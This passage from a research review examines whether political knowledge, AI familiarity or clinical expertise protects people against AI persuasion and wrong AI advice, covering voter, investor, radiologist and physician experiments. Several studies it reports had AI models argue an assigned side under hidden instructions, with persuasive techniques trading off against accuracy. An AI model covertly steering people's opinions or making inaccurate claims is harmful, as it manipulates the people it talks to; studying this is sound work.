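The correlation probably understates how much people noticed. Someone can spot a wrong figure and take it for an honest mistake, and any errors by the automated checker would also weaken the correlation. The correlation also pools all listeners, so a well-informed minority could have noticed more than the rest. Even so, there is little sign that listeners resisted inaccurate arguments selectively, as they would need to do to be a useful safeguard.

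The number of claims may be part of the reason. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or roughly one every 23 seconds in a conversation of typical length. When the researchers restricted it to messages about as long and as slow as the debaters', it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

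Earlier experiments also suggested that facts were the main source of AI's persuasive power. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Telling a model to provide information made it 27 percent more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. These experiments mainly examined the models' size, training and tactics, not which listeners resisted them.

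Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested the role of facts in AI persuasion. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, they had AI models argue to voters for one of the two leading candidates. In Canada, the preferences of people who heard the case for one candidate and people who heard the case for the other ended up 10.0 points apart on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, the gap fell to 4.2 points. In Poland, it fell from 9.9 to 2.2 points. The voters knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to a summary by Nature Asia (2025).

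If AI persuasion depends on factual claims, people who know an issue could be better at resisting it because they can check the claims against what they know. But the AI chooses which facts to present. A voter who knows the unemployment figures may know nothing about the job training studies that the AI cites. To resist a one-sided argument whose facts are all true, a voter would have to know what the AI had left out.

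### Political interest, news and education

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, announced in advance that they would test whether some people were easier to persuade. Their 1,523 American participants considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Most discussed a proposal with an LLM for three minutes before supporting or opposing it. The model had a hidden instruction to argue for one side in some conversations and no assigned side in others.

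Models with the hidden instruction moved people over 10 percentage points further towards the assigned side than models without it. The researchers detected no persuasion by models that discussed the issue naturally.

They then tested whether persuasion varied with political interest, breadth of news consumption, familiarity with LLMs, trust in LLMs or belief that LLMs are neutral. None of the five made a significant difference once they corrected for the number of tests, whether they analysed the two kinds of conversation together or separately.

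A null result of this kind can settle little, as the results for political interest show. When models argued for a side, the odds of a participant choosing the conservative position were about 3.3 times as high after a conservative argument as after a liberal one. Each additional standard deviation of political interest multiplied this ratio by an estimated 0.76, which would reduce it to about 2.5. The reported p-value of 0.049 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.58 to 1.00, so the data are consistent with anything from strong protection to none. The estimate for natural conversations was in the opposite direction, and Aldahoul and colleagues treat both estimates as noise. Even if the protection was real, the models still influenced the positions of people with above-average interest in politics.

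Political interest and news habits are also only proxies for political knowledge, since someone may watch the news every evening and still do badly on a quiz about how taxes work.

Party was the only characteristic whose effect remained statistically significant after correction. People moved about 6 points less when the AI argued against their own party's position. This fits the receive-and-accept model, but the researchers had predicted no difference, and their pilot study had suggested the opposite. They want the result replicated before anyone relies on it.

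There is even less evidence about general education. Aldahoul and colleagues included education in their statistical model, but only to adjust for differences in people's opinions. That adjustment can account for graduates being more liberal on immigration, for example, but it doesn't test whether an AI changes graduates' opinions less than other people's.

Lin and colleagues searched more broadly with a causal forest, a machine-learning method that repeatedly divides participants by their characteristics to find groups that responded differently. They included 19 characteristics in Canada and 18 in Poland, among them education and political interest. The most important characteristic in Canada was general trust in AI, and people who trusted AI more changed their views more. In Poland it was age, and older people changed their views less.

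Education didn't rank first in either country, but that is weak evidence that it has no effect. The Canadian analysis included only the 766 people who had experienced the AI's standard strategy, and the researchers set some of them aside to test the results. The researchers ranked each characteristic by how often the forest model used it to divide people. Such rankings tend to favour measures with many possible values, like age in years, over those with only a few, like level of schooling.

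Lin and colleagues also recontacted participants from a similar experiment before the 2024 American presidential election and asked how closely they had followed news about the candidates. They found no clear evidence that the AI's effect on candidate preference had faded faster among those who followed the news closely.

Comparing the experiments suggests that familiarity with a topic may limit the AI's influence. In the American presidential experiment, people who heard the case for Kamala Harris and people who heard the case for Donald Trump ended up only 2.9 points apart. The corresponding gap on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics was 22.7 points. Most Americans had heard a great deal about Trump and probably much less about psychedelics law. But party loyalty could explain the difference just as well, and the ballot figure excludes people with strong views on the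 measure.

### Familiarity with AI

Knowing how LLMs work might help someone resist an AI's arguments even if they know nothing about the issue. In 2025 Jillian Fisher and colleagues tested this with 299 Americans, who used a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot while forming political opinions and dividing up a public budget. The biased chatbots influenced even people from the opposing party. People who knew more about AI were less affected, but the relationship was weak.

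Aldahoul and colleagues found no such protection from familiarity with LLMs in their larger sample. Using a chatbot every day may teach people little about its weaknesses, so familiarity and knowledge may have different effects. Protection may also not increase steadily with knowledge. A 2024 experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries advice from an AI or a person on a national security task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its help. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most.

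The usual tests measure whether persuasion rises or falls steadily with knowledge, so they could miss an effect that follows a curve like this. If people with a little AI knowledge are more vulnerable than both beginners and experts, a straight line fitted through all three groups may look flat. The curve also suggests that a short introduction to AI could make some people more trusting before further learning makes them more careful.

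Trust in AI is different from knowledge of it. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, Canadians who trusted AI more were persuaded more, but those who trusted it less may have been resisting its arguments whether or not they were correct.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) shows that distrust of an AI can lead people to resist a correct argument. In this experiment, people discussed a mistaken belief about economics with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it. Being told beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their party made people less willing to give up the mistake. The researchers found no evidence that this warning had a different effect on people who said they knew the topic well.

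Another weakness of comparing people by AI knowledge is that those who know about AI also differ from others in age, education and many other ways. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who receives the knowledge, as in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), where some participants read a general warning before an LLM tried to persuade them.

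### Self-rated expertise in choosing stocks

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested self-rated expertise outside politics. They asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank three real but unnamed pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. An AI then argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of the participant's view, and participants ranked the companies again.

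The researchers compared 152 people who called themselves beginner or intermediate investors with 88 who called themselves advanced or expert. They measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each company moved. Swapping the top two companies gives a distance of 2, and reversing the whole order gives 4. On average, the less expert group moved 1.40 towards the AI's ranking and the more expert group moved 0.96. In the less expert group, 52.0 percent changed their ranking, compared with 38.6 percent in the more expert group.

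Neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. Three other differences were significant. The less expert group felt more influenced by the AI, and their confidence in their rankings rose more after talking to it. The more expert group rated the AI higher on moral trust.

The experiment also varied whether the AI tailored its case to the participant's circumstances and values, while keeping the evidence and recommendation the same. Tailoring raised the share of participants who changed their ranking, from 35.0 to 59.2 percent. The researchers found no reliable sign that tailoring worked less well on self-described experts.

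It is hard to say whether the experts were right to change their rankings less. The researchers chose companies that could reasonably be ranked in several ways, so the AI's recommendation was neither right nor wrong. An expert who kept the original ranking may have recognized that the AI's case was one-sided, or may have been too confident to consider a reasonable argument. The experts' higher moral trust at least suggests that they were not hostile to the AI. The experiment included no complete novices, since all participants had invested before.

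### Why comparisons between groups are weak evidence

A study that is large enough to show that an AI persuades people is usually too small to show whom it persuades most. Suppose *N* people take part, half of them talk to a persuasive AI, and opinions vary with a standard deviation of σ. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in an estimate, is then:

standard error of the AI's average effect = 2σ ÷ √N

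Now suppose half the participants are well informed, and the researchers want to know whether the AI's effect differs between the two halves. Each half has its own estimate based on only *N*/2 people, and the uncertainties in the two estimates combine:

standard error of the difference between the two effects = 4σ ÷ √N

Estimates of how much the AI's effect differs between two groups are twice as uncertain as estimates of its average effect. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself, and detecting a difference half that size takes 16 times as many.

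With 1,500 participants and a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference between an AI's effects on informed and uninformed people is about 2.1 points. If the AI moved uninformed people by 10 points and informed people by 7, the study would miss that difference about 70 percent of the time. Aldahoul and colleagues had about 1,500 participants, although each gave up to four answers. They stopped recruiting because there was little chance of finding an effect of natural conversations, not because they had enough people to compare groups.

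The stock-picking experiment was much smaller. With groups of 152 and 88, it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 0.38 standard deviations or more. The difference in movement towards the AI was 0.28.

Testing many characteristics creates the opposite problem, false positives. If none of 14 characteristics mattered and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5 percent level would still be about 51 percent. Researchers correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test, but they then miss more real differences. The result for issue knowledge in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments easily passed such a correction, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It is still unclear what a smaller lead over human persuaders means.

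Self-ratings also mix knowledge with confidence, and people who think of themselves as experts may be reluctant to admit that an AI changed their minds. In the stock-picking experiment, the two groups differed more in how influenced they felt (0.47 standard deviations) than in how much they changed their judgments (0.28).

To learn whether informed people reject false claims but not true ones, researchers would need to have the AI argue for true factual claims with some people and false ones with others, then compare how often informed and uninformed people accept each. Larger samples and better measures of knowledge alone still wouldn't show this. It is easier to test in medicine, where researchers can choose patients whose diagnosis they already know.

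## Clinicians given wrong AI advice: how much experience helps

Medical researchers who know a patient's true diagnosis can plant errors in an AI's advice and count how many clinicians follow the wrong advice. Most of these experiments compare experienced clinicians with less experienced ones, and one team gave doctors a task it had already tried on lay people. The experiments test overreliance, but few involve much persuasion, because the advice is often only a label or a mark on an image.

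### Radiologists reading mammograms and brain scans

Later researchers usually start from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They assigned each one a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. With each image, the radiologists saw a category that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

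| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years in the field, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, they were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced radiologists, but they still got more than half of the images wrong.

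All three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right, so the very experienced radiologists did not resist wrong advice simply by resisting all advice. From these figures, d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, is roughly at least 0 for the inexperienced group, 0.2 for the middle group and 0.8 for the very experienced group. These are minimums because a radiologist who got an image wrong may have chosen a category that was neither the true one nor the AI's.

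Most of the gain in accuracy came from the very experienced group. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, moderately experienced radiologists were only 5 percentage points more accurate than inexperienced ones. The very experienced group had just five people, and a rough 95 percent confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 34 to 57 percent. Even the low end is above the average of either other group, so the difference is probably real, though its size is uncertain. However, when the AI suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely to follow it than moderately experienced ones, with an average bias score of 4.0 compared with 2.4. The very experienced group scored 1.2.

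The table compares radiologists' accuracy after wrong suggestions with their accuracy after right ones, not with their accuracy when reading alone. The fall of about 37 points among the very experienced radiologists therefore combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice, and the experiment can't separate the two. If they would have scored 65 percent alone, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 17 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 20. If they would have scored 50 percent alone, wrong suggestions lowered it by less than 5 points.

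In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the error rate was far higher than in systems in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the readings. Sánchez concludes that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but that the experiment can't show how often it would mislead them at work.

In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, once with AI and once without. On some scans the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 63 percent of readings without AI, but in only 23 percent when they saw the false finding. The figure fell from 60 to 47 percent for moderately experienced readers and was 63 percent either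 way for very experienced readers.

The groups had done about equally well on these scans without AI, so the very experienced readers seem to have differed mainly in how they handled the advice. But each group's percentages come from only 30 readings, and one or two unusually stubborn or trusting readers could have produced much of the pattern.

In both experiments the AI made a suggestion that a reader could inspect, but an AI can also mislead people by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. The readers' median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it, so professional practice did not prevent omission errors. The test included unusually many AI mistakes and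 was too small to give a reliable estimate for ordinary screening.

### Errors planted in a chatbot's diagnoses

An LLM can give a doctor a diagnosis and a fluent argument for it. The randomized trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is one of the few to test doctors on such advice. It involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken an AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically.

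The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and their usual references, but did not have to. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors who didn't know which group each physician was in marked the answers, giving credit for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

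Physicians given AI recommendations that contained errors scored 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for those given recommendations without errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct 76.1 percent of the time in the group given errors and 90.5 percent of the time in the other group.

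These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the first group's cases had no planted error. If those physicians did as well as the others on the three clean cases, they scored about 62 percent on the three flawed ones, or 23 points lower. Only about 70 percent of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician, so some never saw the errors. The drop was probably larger among those who did.

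The trial shows that trained doctors are vulnerable to a chatbot's errors even when they are free to ignore it. It can't show whether they are better protected than lay people, because every participant was a physician. A lay person would probably have caught fewer of the errors, but might also have scored poorly without AI. The trial also can't show whether the AI course helped because, as Sánchez points out, it had no group of physicians who hadn't taken it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested ways of prompting physicians to be more careful (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

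Sánchez cites a 2021 experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same incorrect advice but attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to accept advice when unsure.

### Doctors and lay people given the same false labels

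Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, came closest to comparing doctors with lay people. They adapted a task they had already given to internet users and psychology students, and recruited practising doctors for it through an online survey platform. The doctors averaged 13.1 years of experience in the first experiment and 10.6 in the second.

Each doctor imagined treating a fictitious rare disease with a fictitious drug of unproven effectiveness. The doctor saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor chose whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. After the last patient, the doctor rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

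The labels were false, and the recovery rates contradicted them. In the first experiment, 70 percent of treated patients and 20 percent of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The drug therefore raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, and the correct rating was 50 for both types of patient. In the second experiment, 70 percent recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

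| | First experiment (105 doctors) | Second experiment (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both types | 50 | 0 |

In both experiments, doctors gave the drug more often to the patients the AI had called highly sensitive, and then judged that it worked better for those patients. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug worked.

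The doctors' choices help explain the first result. The average doctor in the first experiment treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only about three untreated for comparison. About 19 of the 27 recovered. With so few untreated patients, doctors could easily credit the drug with all of those recoveries, and their average rating of 69.5 is close to the 70 percent recovery rate among treated patients.

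This explanation fits the second experiment less well. The average doctor treated 11 of the "low sensitivity" patients and left 19 untreated. About eight of the 11 and 13 of the 19 would have recovered, almost the same proportion. The doctors had seen many patients get better without the drug, but still rated its effectiveness for this group at 47.2 on average. Those who had treated more of these patients tended to rate it higher (a correlation of 0.57), perhaps because they had seen more treatments followed by recoveries.

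Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025) published the lay version a year earlier, in *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*. They tested 99 internet users with the effective drug and 170 psychology students with the useless one. The labels were just as false, but the researchers did not attribute them to an AI. They also told some participants that money for the drug was tight and others that it was plentiful, although everyone could afford to treat all 60 patients.

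The table below shows, in standard deviations, how far the labels moved each group's treatment choices and effectiveness ratings. The lay figures are rough estimates, calculated by dividing each reported test statistic by the square root of the group's size.

| Influence of the false labels | Lay people, ample budget | Doctors | Lay people, tight budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: treatment choices | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
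| Effective drug: ratings | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Useless drug: treatment choices | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Useless drug: ratings | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The doctors did not have to work within a budget, so the lay people with ample budgets are the closest comparison. The labels influenced the doctors at least as much as these lay people on all four measures. The largest difference was in treatment choices for the effective drug, where the lay people treated the two types of patient at similar rates, while the doctors' rates differed by 34 points.

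The comparison doesn't show that medical training makes people more gullible, because the doctors and lay people took part in separate experiments and only the doctors heard that an AI had produced the labels. Vinas and colleagues also point out that most doctors learn to follow established classifications and protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. Doing so can be sensible for an unfamiliar disease, but this justifies the doctors' treatment choices better than their final ratings, in which they judged only how well the drug had worked.

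The fictitious disease limits the comparison more seriously. It prevented differences in medical knowledge from affecting the results, but it also made the doctors' domain expertise useless, because they couldn't check the AI's labels against anything they knew about the disease or how the drug might work. The study therefore tested how well people learn cause and effect from individual cases, and doctors were no better at this than other people. This is good evidence that a medical qualification gives no general immunity to a false AI label, but it is much weaker evidence of how a cardiologist would judge an AI's claim about a common heart condition.

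The doctors got prompt feedback, which Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for reliable intuition, but they had only 60 patients to learn from, and recovery was partly a matter of chance. At the end of the first experiment, they rated the AI's classification 3.65 out of 5 for reliability. Neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI detectably predicted whom they had treated. Because the labels were never correct, the experiments can't show whether doctors would have followed accurate labels more closely than false ones.

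### Students, trainees and qualified staff

Comparisons between students and qualified staff can reflect differences in professional knowledge, but they have problems of their own. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, 40 qualified radiographers and 54 students judged whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an abnormality. Each participant saw three of 21 examinations and judged each one first alone, then after seeing a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally after seeing the AI's verdict. The AI was a real system that had performed well in the laboratory, but it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

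| | Students | Qualified radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: accuracy before → after | 59.0% → 49.4% | 68.6% → 64.3% |
| AI right: accuracy before → after | 44.3% → 57.3% | 50.5% → 65.2% |

The radiographers lost less than half as much accuracy as the students when the AI was wrong, and they gained slightly more when it was right. Students also reported changing their minds after seeing the AI's verdict in 32.7 percent of cases, compared with 19.3 percent for radiographers. These results would fit the idea that training helps people resist wrong advice while still accepting correct advice, but the evidence is weak because the differences in accuracy between the two groups were not statistically significant and the radiographers' final accuracy with wrong advice comes from only 39 decisions.

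The task may not have given the radiographers much chance to use their training. Before seeing any AI feedback, they were correct 57.4 percent of the time and students 49.9 percent, when guessing would score about 50 percent. People who can barely tell a normal X-ray from an abnormal one have little basis for correcting an AI. Small screens may be part of the reason for the low scores, since more than 40 percent of participants used a mobile phone and only 3 percent used the kind of workstation that hospitals use for reading images.

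Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the largest difference between fully trained clinicians and trainees, in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*. They asked 21 clinicians, about half of whom had completed their medical training, to read notes on real children and decide whether to refer them for an autism evaluation. Each clinician judged four children, two with an AI that underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a decision. When the AI was wrong, the fully trained clinicians were correct 66.7 percent of the time, while the trainees were never correct.

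Those percentages represent four correct decisions out of six and none out of four. Leroy and colleagues report that the effect of the AI's errors differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.031). But Fisher's exact test, which suits very small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the ten decisions made with wrong advice. One of the two cases behind those decisions was also flawed, because the researchers had mistakenly left in a sentence giving the right answer, that the child had autism. Without that case, the comparison is two correct decisions out of two against none out of two.

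Without the AI, the fully trained clinicians were only slightly more accurate than the trainees (68.2 percent against 65.0 percent). But they were considerably more confident, averaging 1.48 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.92 for the trainees. When the AI's suggestions were correct, they did worse than the trainees (56.3 percent against 68.8 percent). Confidence could account for both results, since a confident clinician is less likely to change an answer whether the AI is right or wrong.

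*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, the study of ear infections, offers some evidence that the effect of experience is gradual. It calculated a ratio for each group that is above 1 when the AI leads people to wrong diagnoses. The ratio was 1.4 for medical students, 1.2 for doctors with up to five years of clinical work, 1.1 for those with six to ten years and 0.9 for those with at least 11. The AI was wrong on only three images, so a larger set might show a less steady decline.

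### A count of the wider literature

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies published between June 2013 and May 2025. Each had at least 30 participants, all of them health professionals with relevant clinical knowledge. Expertise was the factor studied most often, in 34 of the 45.

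Only two studies reported that experts were less likely than non-experts to follow incorrect AI advice. Five studies found that experts agreed with the AI less often than non-experts did, and another five found no clear relationship between expertise and agreement. AI improved the performance of both groups about equally in nine studies, while non-experts gained more in six and experts gained more in two.

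Most of the studies in this count measured the benefits of AI, which reveal little about protection from wrong advice. Non-experts can gain more from good advice simply because they make more mistakes without it. The two studies that bear directly on wrong advice favour experts, but they are only two of the 34. The count also gives small, imprecise studies the same weight as large, precise ones, so the nine studies that found similar gains don't establish that expertise makes no difference.

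The requirement of at least 30 participants excluded experiments as small as the mammography and aneurysm studies, which found some of the clearest benefits of experience. Most of the remaining studies concerned diagnosis from images or video. Only three used LLMs, and only two took place in real clinical settings.

Jackson and colleagues think that experts' lower trust in AI is broadly appropriate, because people who already perform well have less to gain from advice. They add that individual clinicians often couldn't tell which recommendations to trust. If so, experts may be right to rely on AI less overall but still reject its advice in the wrong cases.

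### Why the results differ

A clinician can reject a wrong answer for good reason only if something they know or can see contradicts it. A skilled reader can find evidence against a wrong category in the mammogram itself. With an invented disease, the only evidence is the outcomes of treatment, and a phone screen may not show the detail a radiographer needs. Experience should help most on tasks that are hard for beginners but manageable for specialists, because both groups would catch the error in an easier case and miss it in a harder one.

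Experience may also make clinicians more willing to stand by their own judgement. In the small aneurysm and autism studies, the more experienced clinicians were hardly better on their own but seemed to resist wrong advice more often, so unaided skill doesn't fully explain the difference.

The frequency of errors is another likely reason. The AI was wrong on 30 percent of the test mammograms, 43 percent of the X-ray examinations and half of the chatbot cases in the group with planted errors. People can learn to distrust an AI that fails this often. In the radiography study, average trust fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale among both students and qualified staff. Clinicians who use a more accurate system will see fewer errors and may check less carefully, so they could miss a larger share of them. The total harm could still be smaller, because there would be fewer errors to miss. A high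 error rate protects people only if they notice it, and the doctors in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues mostly didn't notice that the labels they worked with were worthless.

Researchers also define experts very differently. In the mammography experiment, the experts averaged more than 15 years as radiologists. In the autism study, they had finished medical training but were not necessarily autism specialists, and in the false-label experiments any doctor qualified. Both the definition of an expert and the choice of what to measure can change the result. Dratsch and colleagues found that their inexperienced and moderately experienced radiologists differed by only 5 points in accuracy when suggestions were wrong, but differed significantly in how readily they followed suggestions that were too high.

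Researchers cannot randomly assign clinical experience, and experienced clinicians also tend to be older and more confident. In four of the five studies of attitudes that Jackson and colleagues found, experts trusted AI less than non-experts did or thought it less helpful. Any of these differences could make experienced clinicians reject more wrong advice without helping them to recognise it. The mammography experiment is some evidence against that explanation, because its most experienced radiologists did just as well as the others when the AI was right.

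## Whether experts reject bad advice or simply reject advice

Experts often trust AI less than novices do, but this protects them only if they resist bad advice more than good advice. Psychologists found signs of indiscriminate resistance decades before LLMs, in experiments where the advice came from a simple rule or formula.

### A rule for picking baseball winners

Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, gave people a rule that usually worked and recorded who used it. Sieck and Arkes (2005) describe the experiment in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*. Participants first took a baseball quiz. Then, for each of 19 years, they had to pick the winner of the Most Valuable Player award from three players, given each player's batting average, home runs, runs batted in and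 his team's place in the standings. The researchers told them that always choosing the player from the highest-placed team would be right about 75 percent of the time.

Anyone who always followed the rule could expect to get about 14 of the 19 right. Participants who did well on the quiz used the rule less than those who did badly and picked significantly fewer winners, but they were more confident.

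Knowing baseball could have helped, because a fan who remembered a year when the award went to someone on a weaker team could ignore the rule for that year and gain a point. But overriding the rule raises a fan's score only if the fan's picks are right more often than the rule's in the years when the fan overrides it, and the knowledgeable participants' picks probably weren't.

Rewarding participants for accuracy made them use the rule less and do worse, according to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, an article on forensic science. Warning them that abandoning the rule would hurt their results made them use it more.

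Arkes and colleagues could not randomly assign knowledge of baseball, so overconfidence was only a likely explanation. Sieck and Arkes tested it more directly. They asked students to judge from five facts whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide, and let them consult an equation that was right 77 percent of the time. The students seldom looked at the equation, were less accurate than it and were highly overconfident. Telling them the right answers as they went along didn't help. In a later experiment, more intensive feedback comparing students' confidence with their accuracy reduced overconfidence, and the students who received it used the equation more and made better judgements.

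Doctors have neglected useful formulas too. Sieck and Arkes cite a hospital where researchers had shown that a simple equation could identify heart disease accurately. Once its use became voluntary, emergency physicians applied it to only 2.8 percent of patients. One proposed reason is that when a doctor and the formula disagree, the doctor can't tell which is right about that patient. Although it may not feel that way, this uncertainty is a logical reason to follow whichever is more accurate overall in every case.

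### How much weight security professionals gave to advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found a similar pattern among people who make forecasts for a living. They asked for an estimate, showed a piece of advice, asked for a second estimate and calculated how far the person had moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight on advice of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. In one task, participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph. Someone who guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 149 has moved 6 pounds out of a possible 20, so their weight on advice is 0.30. The stranger weighed 164 pounds. The guess is now off by 15 pounds instead of 21, but splitting the difference would have reduced the error to 11 pounds, and adopting the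 advice would have reduced it to 1.

Lay people commonly discount advice too. When the advice comes from one other person chosen at random, a weight of 0.5 is usually best, because averaging two equally good guesses cancels out some of the error. People typically give such advice a weight of only 0.30 to 0.35. Logg and colleagues also tested an algorithm that drew on 314 people's guesses. They put the best weight for its advice at 1, but participants gave it 0.34.

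To test whether expertise mattered, Logg and colleagues recruited 70 American national security professionals and 301 online participants. Everyone guessed the weight in the photograph and made three forecasts, about Tesla's car deliveries, international sanctions over a cyber attack, and the date Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union. Some participants heard that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people, but both groups received the same numerical advice.

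The professionals took much less advice than the lay people, by 0.60 standard deviations. Lay people gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm, whereas the professionals heavily discounted advice from both algorithms and people. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* puts the average weight professionals gave to advice at between 0.15 and 0.30, even on tasks unrelated to their work. The professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the lay people's when the advice came from an algorithm, and about equally accurate when it came from people.

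Working in security does little to help someone guess a stranger's weight, so the professionals' reluctance to take advice on that task looks more like a habit than a use of special knowledge. But the professionals were also older on average than the other group, and all but three were men, so some of the difference between the groups may not come from expertise.

To tell whether someone is selective, we need to know how good the advice was as well as how much weight they gave it. Logg and colleagues measured forecasting errors with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.50 whether or not the event happens.

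| Forecast | Probability in the advice | What happened | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | No | 0.08 |
| Britain begins the formal exit process before July 2017 | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |
| Sanctions follow a cyber attack before the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes | 1.55 |

The advice about Tesla was good, but the advice about sanctions was badly wrong, and anyone who ignored it was right to. The accuracy comparison pooled all three forecasts, so it can't show whether the professionals resisted the misleading advice more than the useful advice. Three events are also a small sample for judging anyone's forecasting, and the sanctions came only two days before the deadline.

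*Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about whether experience in a field generally makes people more reluctant to use algorithms. It also describes work in which security experts used their knowledge to check that they had forgotten nothing, while novices relied on theirs to find the answer. An expert who treats an AI as a checklist will adopt fewer of its answers, but may still benefit when it includes something they missed.

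### Right and wrong suggestions in endoscopy

The endoscopy study offers a more direct test because it reports experts' and non-experts' responses to right and wrong suggestions separately. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, 22 endoscopists judged whether videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, showed cancer or its early precursors. In one arm, they judged each video first without AI and then with an AI that highlighted suspicious areas. RAIR and RSR can be calculated from the researchers' counts.

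| | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR: wrong answers corrected when the AI was right | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
| RSR: right answers kept when the AI was wrong | 37 of 52 (71%) | 13 of 18 (72%) |

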